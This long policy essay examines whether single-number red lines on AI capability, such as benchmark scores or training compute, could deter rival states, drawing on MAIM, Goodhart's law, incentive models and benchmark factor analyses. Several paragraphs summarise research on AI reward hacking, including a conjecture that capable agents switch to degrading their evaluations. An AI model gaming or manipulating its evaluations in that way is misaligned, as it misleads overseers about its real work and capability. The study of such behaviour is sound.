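# Single-metric red lines on AI capability and how rival states can game them

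## Red lines, capability metrics and the appeal of a single number

In international politics, a red line is a limit that one state tells another not to cross, on pain of sanctions, sabotage or force. Governments have mostly drawn such lines around weapons. *Crossing the Red Line*, by Robinson, Diehl and Pack, discusses two cases. President Obama threatened to retaliate if the Syrian government used chemical weapons in its civil war, and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, drew a literal red line on a chart at the United Nations to mark the stage of uranium enrichment that Iran must not pass. Writers on AI policy have since proposed red lines for artificial intelligence, under which a state that fears what a rival's AI could do would set a limit on that AI and threaten to act if the rival crossed it.

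The obvious way to define a red line on AI capability is with a number, such as a test score or the amount of computation used to build a model. A number makes the line precise, but it also gives a rival state something precise to work around, because any one number measures only some of the many things an AI system can do well or badly.

### A threat and an assurance

Altman and Miller, political scientists who study nuclear proliferation, describe red lines as limits on nuclear capabilities beyond which a country risks a punitive response. A state worried about a neighbour's bomb can draw the line at enriching uranium, building a weapon or testing one, and each choice leaves the neighbour different ways to advance its programme without crossing the line. With AI, the declaring state is the one that draws the line and threatens to respond, and the target state is the one whose AI development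 the line is meant to limit.

A threat deters only if it comes with an assurance. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a gunman's warning not to take another step deters only a listener who believes that stopping will keep him alive. A state that threatens to punish a rival for crossing a red line is therefore also implicitly promising to leave it alone if it stays below the line. If the rival expects sabotage whatever it does, it gains nothing from restraint and may as well race. For the assurance to work, the line must be drawn so that the rival can tell, before it acts, which side it is on.

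### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the best-known version of deterrence by sabotage. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

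The argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that had it alone might quickly develop the means to neutralise other states' weapons, for instance by locating every nuclear submarine at sea. A state that built it and lost control of it would also endanger all the others. Rivals lose in both cases, so they have reason to stop the project early. Their options range from covertly degrading a training run to cyberattacks to missile strikes on datacentres. Hendrycks and colleagues think that the great powers are already in this position. To make it more stable, they recommend that each side explain its escalation ladder in advance, that AI facilities be built far from cities, and that there be some transparency about what happens inside them.

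Mutual assured destruction threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens interference before a rival has built a dangerous AI system, as Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics. MAIM therefore depends heavily on its trigger. Everybody can tell when a nuclear weapon has gone off, but a state that means to strike first has to decide, from outside and on partial evidence, that a rival's research has gone too far.

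The main red line is an "intelligence recursion", which Hendrycks and Khoja describe as fully autonomous AI research and development, as distinct from AI assisting human researchers. Hendrycks gives the example of thousands of AIs doing all of the research themselves. An appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy* adds a short list of "critical capabilities", which are highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues define these limits in words, without a test score or an amount of computation. Critics object to this vagueness, which Hendrycks and Khoja partly defend.

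### The talks between Washington and Beijing

By late 2026, diplomats had agreed to less than theorists had proposed. Xi Jinping paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which put the next exchange in November. The White House, which prefers the term "super intelligence", also promised a meeting by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that these measures have no enforcement or verification and would not restrain either country's AI development. She classes them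 as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that rivals take to reduce the risk of accidents, rather than as arms control.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the two leaders had nonetheless agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that no AI should launch a major military action on its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). More than a week later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).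 The leaders were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

The Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent described it, covers what armies may do with AI but does not limit how capable the AI may become. The September measures don't either, so these talks produced no capability limit that could have been tied to a score. Washington does limit the hardware that China can buy. Bessent said that the H200, the second tier of Nvidia's AI chips, was still the most advanced one available to Chinese buyers under licence. But an export control only withholds a good. It is not a red line in the sense used here, because it involves no threat to punish China for what it builds with the chips it already has.

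### From capability to metric

To turn a limit stated in words into a numerical one, a government has to choose what to measure. This choice involves several things that are easy to confuse, and each has a parallel in hiring a doctor.

Strategic capability is the power that a rival state gains from its AI, whether or not anyone has measured it, and this power is what the declaring state fears. A metric is a measured number that stands in for that capability. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which AI systems earn a score. In medical training, the capability is a doctor's skill in treating patients, the metric is the final grade, and the benchmark is the exam that every candidate sits.

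Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as one addition or one multiplication. Inference compute is the computation the trained model uses when it works on a task. If the model were a doctor, training compute would be all the hours of study before qualifying, and inference compute would be the time spent on one patient's case.

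A model's benchmark score is unknown until someone has built all or much of the model and run the test. Developers control training compute from the start, because they decide how many chips to run and for how long. A red line on compute can therefore constrain them before the feared system exists. However, compute measures only what goes into training, so it gives some indication of a model's capability but less than a benchmark score does.

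### The case for one number

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists seven conditions that deterrence would require in this setting. Three concern the red line itself: the declaring state must be able to communicate it clearly, the declaring state must be able to monitor it, and the target must have no way of doing the unwanted thing without crossing it. A number meets the first two conditions far better than a description does.

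Suppose that the declaring state forbids any AI capable of "highly sophisticated cyberattack". The target state replies that its new model finds software flaws so that its own engineers can repair them, which may well be true. Finding a flaw takes the same skill whether the aim is to patch it or exploit it, so the two governments end up arguing about purposes, which neither can inspect. Suppose instead that the declaring state forbids any model that solves more than, say, 60 of the 100 tasks on an agreed test, or any training run above an agreed number of operations. The governments then only have to establish whether the limit was exceeded. An inspector does not need to know what the model is for, and the declaring state does not need to prove bad faith before it responds.

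A numerical red line also helps with gradual progress. MIRI uses the term "salami slicing" for a rival that advances in steps so small that no single one seems to justify a response. Automation of research is especially open to this, since each new model speeds up human researchers a little more, and the remaining human contribution may shrink for years with no clear point at which it ends. A numerical line settles which step calls for a response. The choice of number will be somewhat arbitrary, as it is with a speed limit. Nothing special happens to a car between 50 and 51, but drivers can still obey the limit and the police can still enforce it.

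A single number also helps assure a target state that it can comply and that it will not be attacked if it does. The state has to pass the rule down to laboratories and engineers, who can design to a figure but not to a vague description. A laboratory could cross a line on hacking ability by accident because, as MIRI observes, developers have not been able to predict how good their next model will be at finding software vulnerabilities. It could hardly do so with a line on training compute, because it can calculate the total before training begins. A published figure also constrains the declaring state. If the count is below the limit, a government looking for a pretext to attack a rival's datacentres has to break its own rule in front of everyone, including allies whose help with sanctions it may want.

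Both sides of the argument over MAIM offer some support for a numerical red line. MIRI's preferred alternative moves the line back to the making of advanced chips and the concentration of computing power in datacentres, which are physical things an observer can hope to count. Hendrycks and Khoja tolerate ambiguity, but they concede that a threat triggered by "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a term with no settled definition) would do little to shape a rival's expectations. A state that took both points seriously would have good reason to look for a number.

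### Goodhart's law

The remaining requirement is that the target should be unable to get what the declaring state fears without crossing the line. Precision does not ensure this, because a line can be clear and easy to monitor but still be drawn in the wrong place.

Worse, a line that starts in the right place may not stay there. Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, described the problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. Policymakers had noticed that certain measures of the money supply moved in step with other parts of the economy, and they hoped to steer the economy by controlling those measures. Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity of this kind tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. This is now called Goodhart's law, and most people know it in the wording that the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised in 1997: a measure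 that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

The textbook example is a school that teaches to the test, which raises grades without improving understanding. A state facing a red line instead wants to keep its number low while its strategic capability grows. It also has more at stake than a school and more means, since a government can redirect whole laboratories to avoid sabotage or having to give up the race. An AI metric that tracked strategic capability quite well when researchers used it only to compare models may track it badly once a high result could trigger the use of force.

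A state targeted by a single-metric red line has three ways to build more powerful AI while avoiding punishment. It can improve capabilities that the metric doesn't measure, so that its AI gets stronger while its score stays the same. It can influence the test through the model it submits, the conditions under which testers run it, and the questions they ask. If a result exceeds the limit, it can dispute what the result shows and prolong the argument for as long as the state that declared the red line is willing to listen.

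## Why a limit on one measure redirects effort: a model with numbers

The first of these responses, improving what nobody measures, does not require cheating. A laboratory that is barred from improving at one thing moves its staff to something else. Economists have studied the opposite problem for decades, in which an employer pays for one thing and the worker neglects the rest. Most of their findings apply to red lines once the incentive is reversed.

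### Rewarding the measurable part of a job

Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) begins with the example of teaching to the test. Critics of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. In the paper's terms, the school is the principal, which wants the work done, and the teacher is the agent, who does the work and decides how to divide effort among tasks. A bonus on one task makes the agent work harder at it. The bonus also discourages work on the other tasks, since the agent could spend that time earning the bonus.

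How much harm this does depends on how the tasks interact. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) defines two tasks as substitutes when effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and as complements when it lowers that cost. A grammar bonus harms debates if drilling grammar leaves a teacher too tired to run them, but it helps both if pupils who know their grammar are easier to teach debating.

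Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that when tasks are substitutes and nobody can measure an essential one, the best contract may contain no bonus. In their example, a builder is renovating a house, and the job is worthless if done with no attention to detail, which is hard to measure. The owner therefore does best to pay a flat fee with no bonus for finishing on time, even though the completion date is easy to check.

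An employer can also steer effort with bans instead of rewards. A firm that cannot measure its salespeople's work well may forbid them to sell other companies' products in working hours, which leaves them more time to sell its own. The ban works because it pushes effort towards whatever is still allowed, and the firm knows where that effort will go and wants it there. A red line may also redirect a rival's effort, but towards work that the state drawing the line fears.

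### Many dimensions, few of them measured

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extended the idea from employees to machines. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, includes only some of them in a robot's objective, and lets the robot optimise. The attributes compete for the same resources, so the robot improves the included ones by taking resources from the omitted ones. If the process converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum.

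Wang and Huang (2026) give a more general version in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They study reward hacking, in which an AI system earns a high score without doing what its designer wanted. In their model, the quality of a piece of work has N dimensions, and the evaluation measures only K of them, where K is smaller than N. The agent has a fixed budget of effort, and effort on any dimension improves it with diminishing returns. The designer attaches a true weight to each dimension. The agent behaves as if a share λ of its motivation came from the evaluation and the remaining 1 − λ from the designer's real aims, which training has partly instilled. It therefore has both reasons to put effort into a measured dimension, but only the second reason to put effort into an unmeasured one.

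They call the ratio between the weight the agent acts on and the true weight the distortion index. Every unmeasured dimension has an index of 1 − λ, the lowest possible value, and they prove that the agent puts less effort into these dimensions than the designer would choose, unless the designer would choose none, in which case the agent also puts in none. Suppose two dimensions are equally valuable, only one is measured, and λ is one half. If the evaluation rewards the measured dimension at its true worth, the agent acts on weights of 1 and 0.5. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the agent divides its effort in proportion to the squares of those weights, which is 4 to 1. Out of 100 units, it puts 80 into the measured dimension and 20 into the other, while the designer wanted 50 in each.

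In the same work, Wang and Huang count an overall score as one dimension, however elaborate the test behind it, because the agent receives only a single number. For AI systems that use tools, they treat a fixed share of the possible pairs of tools as new dimensions of quality. Ten tools can be paired in 45 ways and twenty in 190, so unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the square of the number of tools, the share of dimensions that is measured shrinks towards zero. That would be a problem for a benchmark written into an agreement and never updated. However, the result depends on counting every interacting pair as a separate dimension, and many of those pairs may have no bearing on strategic capability.

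### From a reward to a ceiling

A red line shifts a target state's effort from what the metric covers to what it misses, because the state wants to keep its number low. A reward has the opposite effect, so a principal who chooses a bad metric at least gets more of what it rewards. A declaring state that chooses a bad metric gets less of one dangerous activity and more of another.

Firms under environmental limits behave like this. The US Clean Air Act restricts air pollution more tightly in some counties than in others. Gibson (2019), in *Regulation-Induced Pollution Substitution*, found that plants under the tighter rules increased their emissions into water by 105%. Regulating a plant also raised air emissions at unregulated plants owned by the same firm.

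An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A state divides a budget of 100 units of money, chips and researchers' time between x, which the metric measures, and y, which it does not. Here, x could be skill at finding software flaws and y could be skill at planning a long operation. Strategic capability is the square root of the product of x and y, so the state needs some of each, but more of one can partly make up for less of the other. With no limit, the state puts 50 units into each, and its capability is 50.

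Now the declaring state forbids any x above 30. The target state chooses 30 and 70, which gives a strategic capability of 45.8, the square root of 2,100. The metric has fallen by 40%, but strategic capability has fallen by only 8%. A government that watched only the metric would overestimate the fall in capability by a factor of nearly five.

The square root is one possible formula. If x and y do the same job equally well, capability is their average, and the target state can move all its effort from one to the other without loss. If neither is useful without the other, capability is the smaller of the two. The table shows the best the target state can do in each case.

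| Limit on x | Average of x and y | Square root of xy | Smaller of x and y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 40 | 50 | 49.0 | 40 |
| 30 | 50 | 45.8 | 30 |
| 20 | 50 | 40.0 | 20 |
| 10 | 50 | 30.0 | 10 |

In the last column, a limit of 30 reduces capability by the full 40%, and extra spending on y is wasted. In the first column, no limit reduces capability. In the middle column, the first cuts have little effect because moving a unit from x to y near the best mix barely reduces capability. To reduce capability by 40%, the declaring state would have to limit x to 10, an 80% cut, and the target state has far more reason to resist a demand of that size.

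What separates the columns is substitutability, meaning here how easily progress on y can replace progress on x in producing strategic capability. (Holmstrom and Milgrom's substitutes compete for the agent's effort. In this example x and y always do that, because they share a budget, and the open question is how well one replaces the other in the result.)

Fisheries offer a rough test, since regulators often limit boats and gear to try to limit the catch. British Columbia restricted the number of salmon vessels in 1969. Reimer's *Multiple Margins of Fishing Behavior* describes how crews kept expanding whatever was still unrestricted, and how limits followed on tonnage, then vessel length, then types of gear, then combining licences. Dupont (1991), in *Testing for Input Substitution in a Regulated Fishery*, found evidence that some vessels in the same fishery could replace restricted inputs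 with unrestricted ones, and doubted that such limits were much use.

But Squires (2016), in *Firm behavior under quantity controls*, found that crews in a Malaysian fishery could not make such replacements because they needed the restricted and unrestricted inputs together. This is close to the table's last column, so limits on inputs could reduce the pressure on fish stocks. The same kind of rule looks hopeless in the other fishery, and nobody could have predicted this difference from the rule's wording.

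### When progress elsewhere shows up in the metric

So far we have assumed that work on y does not affect the metric, but in real tests it usually does. An AI model that gets better at planning will probably also solve a few more of the hacking tasks, because those take planning too. Spillover is the degree to which progress on an unmeasured dimension also raises the metric.

Suppose each unit of y adds half a point to the metric, making it x + 0.5y. With 50 and 50, the metric starts at 75. The declaring state again demands a 40% cut, to 45. Shifting to 30 and 70 no longer meets the limit, because it scores 65. The best choice is now x = 22.5 and y = 45, with each contributing half of the permitted 45 points. Capability is then 31.8, a fall of 36%, compared with 8% without spillover. If each unit of y added only a quarter of a point, the same 40% cut in the metric would still reduce capability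 by 25%.

The target state in this example spends only 67.5 of its 100 units, because spending any of the other 32.5 would push the metric over the line. In the version without spillover, a target state held to x = 30 regains its old capability of 50 when its budget reaches 113, and its capability keeps rising as the budget grows further. With spillover of one half, its capability cannot exceed 31.8 on any budget. Since spending on AI grows from year to year, this difference may matter more than the size of the initial cut.

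It also gives the target state a strong reason to reduce the spillover. If its engineers found a way to improve y that added only a quarter of a point per unit to the metric, and the line stayed at 45, its best split would be about 27 and 73, and capability would rise back to 44.2.

Wang and Huang consider a similar case in which measured performance is rewarded rather than capped. When effort on a measured dimension also improves an unmeasured one, the unmeasured one is neglected less, but some neglect persists as long as the two are imperfectly correlated. The same is true of a ceiling, where a spillover of one half leaves the target state slightly better off than the 30 it would have if the metric counted x and y equally.

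So a single red line can hold if the unmeasured dimension is a poor substitute for the measured one, or if progress on it also shows up in the metric. If neither is true, the line is what theorists of coercion call incomplete, because it leaves open another route to the outcome it was meant to prevent.

### Four ways for a metric and a goal to come apart

Shifting effort is only one of the mechanisms that people group under Goodhart's law, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. The regulator in their paper cannot observe its goal directly, so it accepts only cases where some metric reaches a threshold. A red line instead accepts only cases where the metric stays below a threshold.

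The regressional variant arises because a metric is the goal plus some noise, so anyone who selects by the metric also selects by the noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone and gets some tall people who cannot play. Under a red line, the noise helps the target state. If a laboratory trains ten equally capable models and tests them all, their scores will vary, and the ones that pass will be those whose scores happened to understate their capability.

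How much this matters depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors produce only a weak effect. But if very large errors are common enough, a higher score among the top scorers can go with a worse result on the goal. The same reasoning should apply to low scores, which a red line selects for. If strong models sometimes fail a test outright, for instance because of a formatting error, a low score would be poor evidence that a model is weak.

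Extremal Goodhart arises when the metric reaches a range that nobody has studied. A wind gauge, for example, may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so its readings no longer relate to damage in the usual way. AI researchers know how test scores relate to capability mostly from commercial models, whose makers wanted them to be good at everything. A state that held x at 10 and put 90 into y would build a system unlike any of those. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate in advance the point at which a proxy stops tracking its goal. The paper is about training AI systems, but a government faces much the same problem when it has to choose a limit before seeing how a rival responds.

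In the causal variant, the regulator's intervention breaks the link between the measure and what it is meant to track. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of someone who uses a model of wind speeds to site windmills, then builds so many that they slow the wind. A red line could fail in the same way if scores on a hacking test have tracked strategic capability because both depend on general programming skill. The declaring state might insist on a lower score, and the target state might obey by removing hacking examples from its training data. The score would drop but the programming skill would remain, so the score would become a poor guide to that skill.

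Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent that has its own aims and knows which metric the regulator uses. The state that moves from 50 and 50 to 30 and 70 is an example, although it breaks no rule. Incentives can make the problem worse. In one story, possibly a legend, British officials in India offered a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Similarly, if a declaring state eased sanctions each time its rival cancelled a large training run, the rival might plan more runs just to cancel them.

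The variants often occur together. Only the last requires a rival with hostile intentions, so the other three could undermine a red line even between states that were both trying to comply.

### Gaming the score and degrading the test

In the 2000s, English hospitals had a waiting-time target for their emergency departments. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes how some of them responded. Some cancelled scheduled operations to move staff to the emergency room, which helped patients who counted towards the target at the expense of those who did not. Others made patients wait in queues of ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and called them beds. Official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients reported this in a survey.

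Cancelling operations shifted effort without changing what the measure meant, whereas relabelling stretchers changed what it recorded. Wang and Huang draw a similar distinction for AI agents. In their Goodhart regime, the agent takes the evaluation as fixed and reallocates its effort around it. In their Campbell regime, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, the agent uses some of its resources to make its work harder to evaluate, so the evaluation effectively covers fewer dimensions. Measuring more things helps in the first regime, but in the second a capable agent may degrade the measures faster than anyone can add them.

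Wang and Huang's theorems cover only the first regime. For the second, they conjecture that agents switch to manipulating the evaluation once their capability reaches some threshold. A weak agent gains more from honest work than from manipulation, but as it grows stronger, the returns to honest work diminish until manipulation becomes more rewarding. They say that their proof is partial. It assumes that evaluation never becomes more effective as the agent becomes more capable, which they consider plausible rather than undeniable, and it depends on a mathematical condition that they have not verified in general.

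Advancing where nothing is measured belongs to the first regime. Influencing the test belongs to the second, and so, more loosely, does disputing its results, since a test no longer works as a measure if nobody accepts them. States might reach the second regime sooner than the conjecture would suggest for an AI agent. In the spillover example, the target state had 32.5 units left over that it could not turn into capability. It could use them to lobby over the test questions or to hide the effect of y on the score, without giving up any capability. This suggests that a red line that does hold down capability also frees resources for undermining the test, but the argument combines a toy model with an unproved conjecture, so it is only a reason for suspicion.

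### What the model leaves out

The example treats the target state as one decision-maker. In practice a government gives the order and laboratories carry it out, and a company that sells its models wants high scores on well-known benchmarks, so its engineers may be slow to move to y. The red line would then work better than the model implies. The engineers may also cross the red line without permission. The example also has the declaring state do nothing after it draws the line. The regulators in British Columbia kept adding limits, and a government could do the same, though each new limit would mean another round of threats.

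Both sides also know the budget. An outside observer can calculate the 8% fall in capability, from 50 to 45.8, only by knowing that the target state has 100 units to spend. With 200 units and the same limit of 30 on x, the target state would have a capability of 71.4, but the metric would still read 30.

The model also leaves out secrecy. A target state with a hidden laboratory could exceed 30 and report 30, so the line would achieve less than it does in the model. Secrecy could help the declaring state too. If it kept the test questions to itself, the target state could not be sure how close it was to the limit and might stay well below it to be safe, though this would weaken the assurance that a clear line is supposed to give.

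The square root and the spillover of one half are invented assumptions. Which column of the table applies to AI depends on whether the abilities of real models rise together or separately, which algebra can't determine.

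## Whether AI capability is one quantity or many

Researchers who test AI models disagree about how the models' abilities relate to one another. Some think a single general factor explains most of the difference between models. A model that beats another at mathematics would then usually beat it at programming and law too, so one good test would be enough to compare them overall. Others think capability is uneven, and a model can be far ahead in one domain and weak in another. A state that draws a single-metric red line is relying on the first view. If that view is right, a rival can hardly improve the abilities the metric misses without also raising its score on the metric.

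### One factor behind many scores

The idea of a general factor comes from psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he attributed this to a general ability. To look for the same pattern in AI, researchers tabulate each model's score on each benchmark. They then apply principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that explains the most variation between models. This sum, called the first principal component, would capture little more than a tenth of the variation if ten benchmarks were unrelated, and all of it if they were perfectly correlated. Factor analysis is a similar method that separates out the variation specific to a single benchmark.

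In AI data, the first component or factor nearly always dominates. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used scores from Artificial Analysis, which runs the same tests on every developer's models. The July 2026 data cover 421 configurations (each is one model at one reasoning-effort setting), but the main results rest on only the 96 with scores on all twelve benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also took its ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, so its similar result is not fully independent. *AGC-Bench* (2026) measured creative work in six domains, which is very different from the usual exam questions, and still found one factor. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) has the highest share and by far the fewest models. The table also includes a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac, which Kearns (2026) reviews in *Quantifying construct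 validity in large language model evaluations*.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variance explained by the first component or factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79.4% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 domains | 81.5% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |

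Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, got a lower figure from a more varied set of tests, which included watching videos and operating a computer. In its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captures about half of the variance. Epoch had to estimate many missing scores because few models have taken every test. The variety of tests probably explains part of the difference, because a study will find a larger common factor when its benchmarks are more alike.

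The same data feed the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best-known attempt to reduce a model's ability to one number. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025). The method places model capability and benchmark difficulty on a single scale, then adjusts both to fit the known scores as closely as possible. It can compare two models that never took the same test by using other models whose tests overlap with theirs. The index now combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI.

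An index of this kind assumes that capability has one dimension, and the assumption mostly works well. Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.90 between the index and its component benchmarks, where 1 would mean that both rank the models identically. The lowest correlation is 0.46, so at least one benchmark measures something that the index largely misses. The size of a step on the scale is also a convention. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 need not be the same gain in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. A government could therefore use such an index to tell which of two models is stronger, but not how much more dangerous the stronger one is.

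### Old models and new ones

Much of the agreement between benchmarks comes from comparing old models with new ones. One benchmark cited by Epoch AI, for example, includes results for models ranging from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to one from 2025. Models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test, which raises the correlations. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half of the variation in the first factor. When Zhu removed the time trend from every benchmark, the first factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This estimate is rough because it uses only 96 configurations, and the true drop could be zero or more than 30 percentage points.

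The trend is real, because newer models are better. But a declaring state will mostly compare a rival's latest model with others released within months of it, and a general factor explains less of the variation among those. In a test closer to the state's problem, Zhu also hid one benchmark and predicted its scores from the remaining eleven. For four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work, a plain average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation between models, and three factors explained 81%. (The advantage of using three factors reversed under a different family of statistical methods, which fitted the data less well.) A government with eleven scores for a rival's model would still be unable to predict about a fifth of the variation on the twelfth.

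Researchers also disagree on how many factors there are. A 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues found three factors across 29 models and labelled them reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. According to Zhu, Maimon and colleagues found eight across 60 models and 44 benchmarks, using a looser rule for what counts as a factor. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) finds that one factor accounts for almost 70% of the variance and that up to three components are distinguishable from chance. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to the choice of tests. Psychologists spent decades assembling test batteries broad enough to cover human intelligence, while AI researchers have used whatever benchmarks were popular.

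### Models with uneven abilities

The best evidence for the second view came in March 2026, when the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds reasoning tests, released ARC-AGI-3. The test is a set of small games on a grid of coloured cells, and players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of the ten people who tried it could finish it. The best AI models of the time could write professional software but scored almost nothing on the test. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the lead with 0.50% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with 0.20%.

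By July some models had improved a great deal, and others that looked just as strong had not. The table compares three of them on ARC-AGI-3 and its predecessor ARC-AGI-2, a set of static puzzles. The figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*, except the approximate one, which The Decoder reported for Anthropic's Fable models as a group.

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% |
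| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | about 20% |

Both tests are supposed to measure reasoning about unfamiliar problems, but the model that came first on one came last on the other. From the ARC-AGI-2 scores alone, the three models would have seemed about equal.

The weakness that had looked like a basic limit of these systems in March was mostly gone by November. On the standard setup, where every developer's model plays through the same plain interface, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in early September (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79% in November (Mowshowitz 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). A second setup, adapted to each developer's models, gives even higher scores.

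The scoring rule makes the rise in scores look steeper than it was, because a player's score on a level is the square of its efficiency relative to a human. A model that needs five times as many moves as a person gets 4%, and one that needs 25% more moves gets 64%. Even so, the improvement seems to come mostly from solving games that earlier models could not solve. ARC Prize had expected AI to finish the games but waste moves, and found instead that once a model has learned how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people.

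Not every developer closed the gap. According to ARC Prize, a version of V4.1 Flash that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in October scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, released three weeks earlier, scored 83.9% and 72.4%. The two models may have been tested on ARC-AGI-3 under different setups, which would explain some of the difference. Even so, Washington's estimate of how far the DeepSeek model was behind would depend heavily on which of the two tests its red line used.

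The ranking of a single company's models can also depend on the benchmark. Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, scored far higher than the cheaper Opus 5.5 on the Remote Labor Index, but Mowshowitz notes that Opus 5.5 keeps a small lead on two benchmarks in which a judge assesses a finished piece of work. Mowshowitz also quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick, who calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI".

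Another way to show that a model's abilities are uneven is to score it against a person in each domain. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and co-authors, defines AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten domains from a standard theory of human intelligence and allots ten points to each. GPT-4 (2023) scores 27 out of 100, and GPT-5 (2025) scores 57. GPT-5 gets all ten points for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories.

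*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that adding up the points lets a high score in one domain hide a complete lack of ability in another. Whether 57 is a fair summary of GPT-5 depends on how far its skill at mathematics can make up for its missing memory. That varies from task to task, so a declaring state could not infer from the total what GPT-5 can do in a war or a laboratory.

### Correlation and spillover

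The two bodies of evidence are more compatible than they look, because a factor that explains 80% of the variance leaves room for large gaps on particular tests, especially new ones. Developers then work on whatever gap a new test exposes. By November the leading models were near the top of all three ARC tests, so anyone who runs a factor analysis on those scores will find that they correlate again.

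Correlations between scores on different capabilities are a poor basis for a red line, because they all come from developers who wanted every score to be high. Suppose ten developers have budgets of different sizes, each spends half on programming and half on biology, and work on one field does nothing to improve the other. The richest developer will have the best model in both fields and the poorest will have the worst, so the two scores will correlate perfectly, and budget size will explain all the variance. Now suppose a rival state forbids one of these developers to exceed a certain programming score. The developer can move its money to biology and improve there without raising its programming score, despite the correlation. To prevent this, the red line needs spillover, where work on biology itself raises the programming score.

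Epoch AI describes the same ambiguity as two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities that each require their own work, and developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. A single-metric red line should hold quite well in the deep world, but in the contingent world a state could avoid it by skipping the work on an ability the metric measures.

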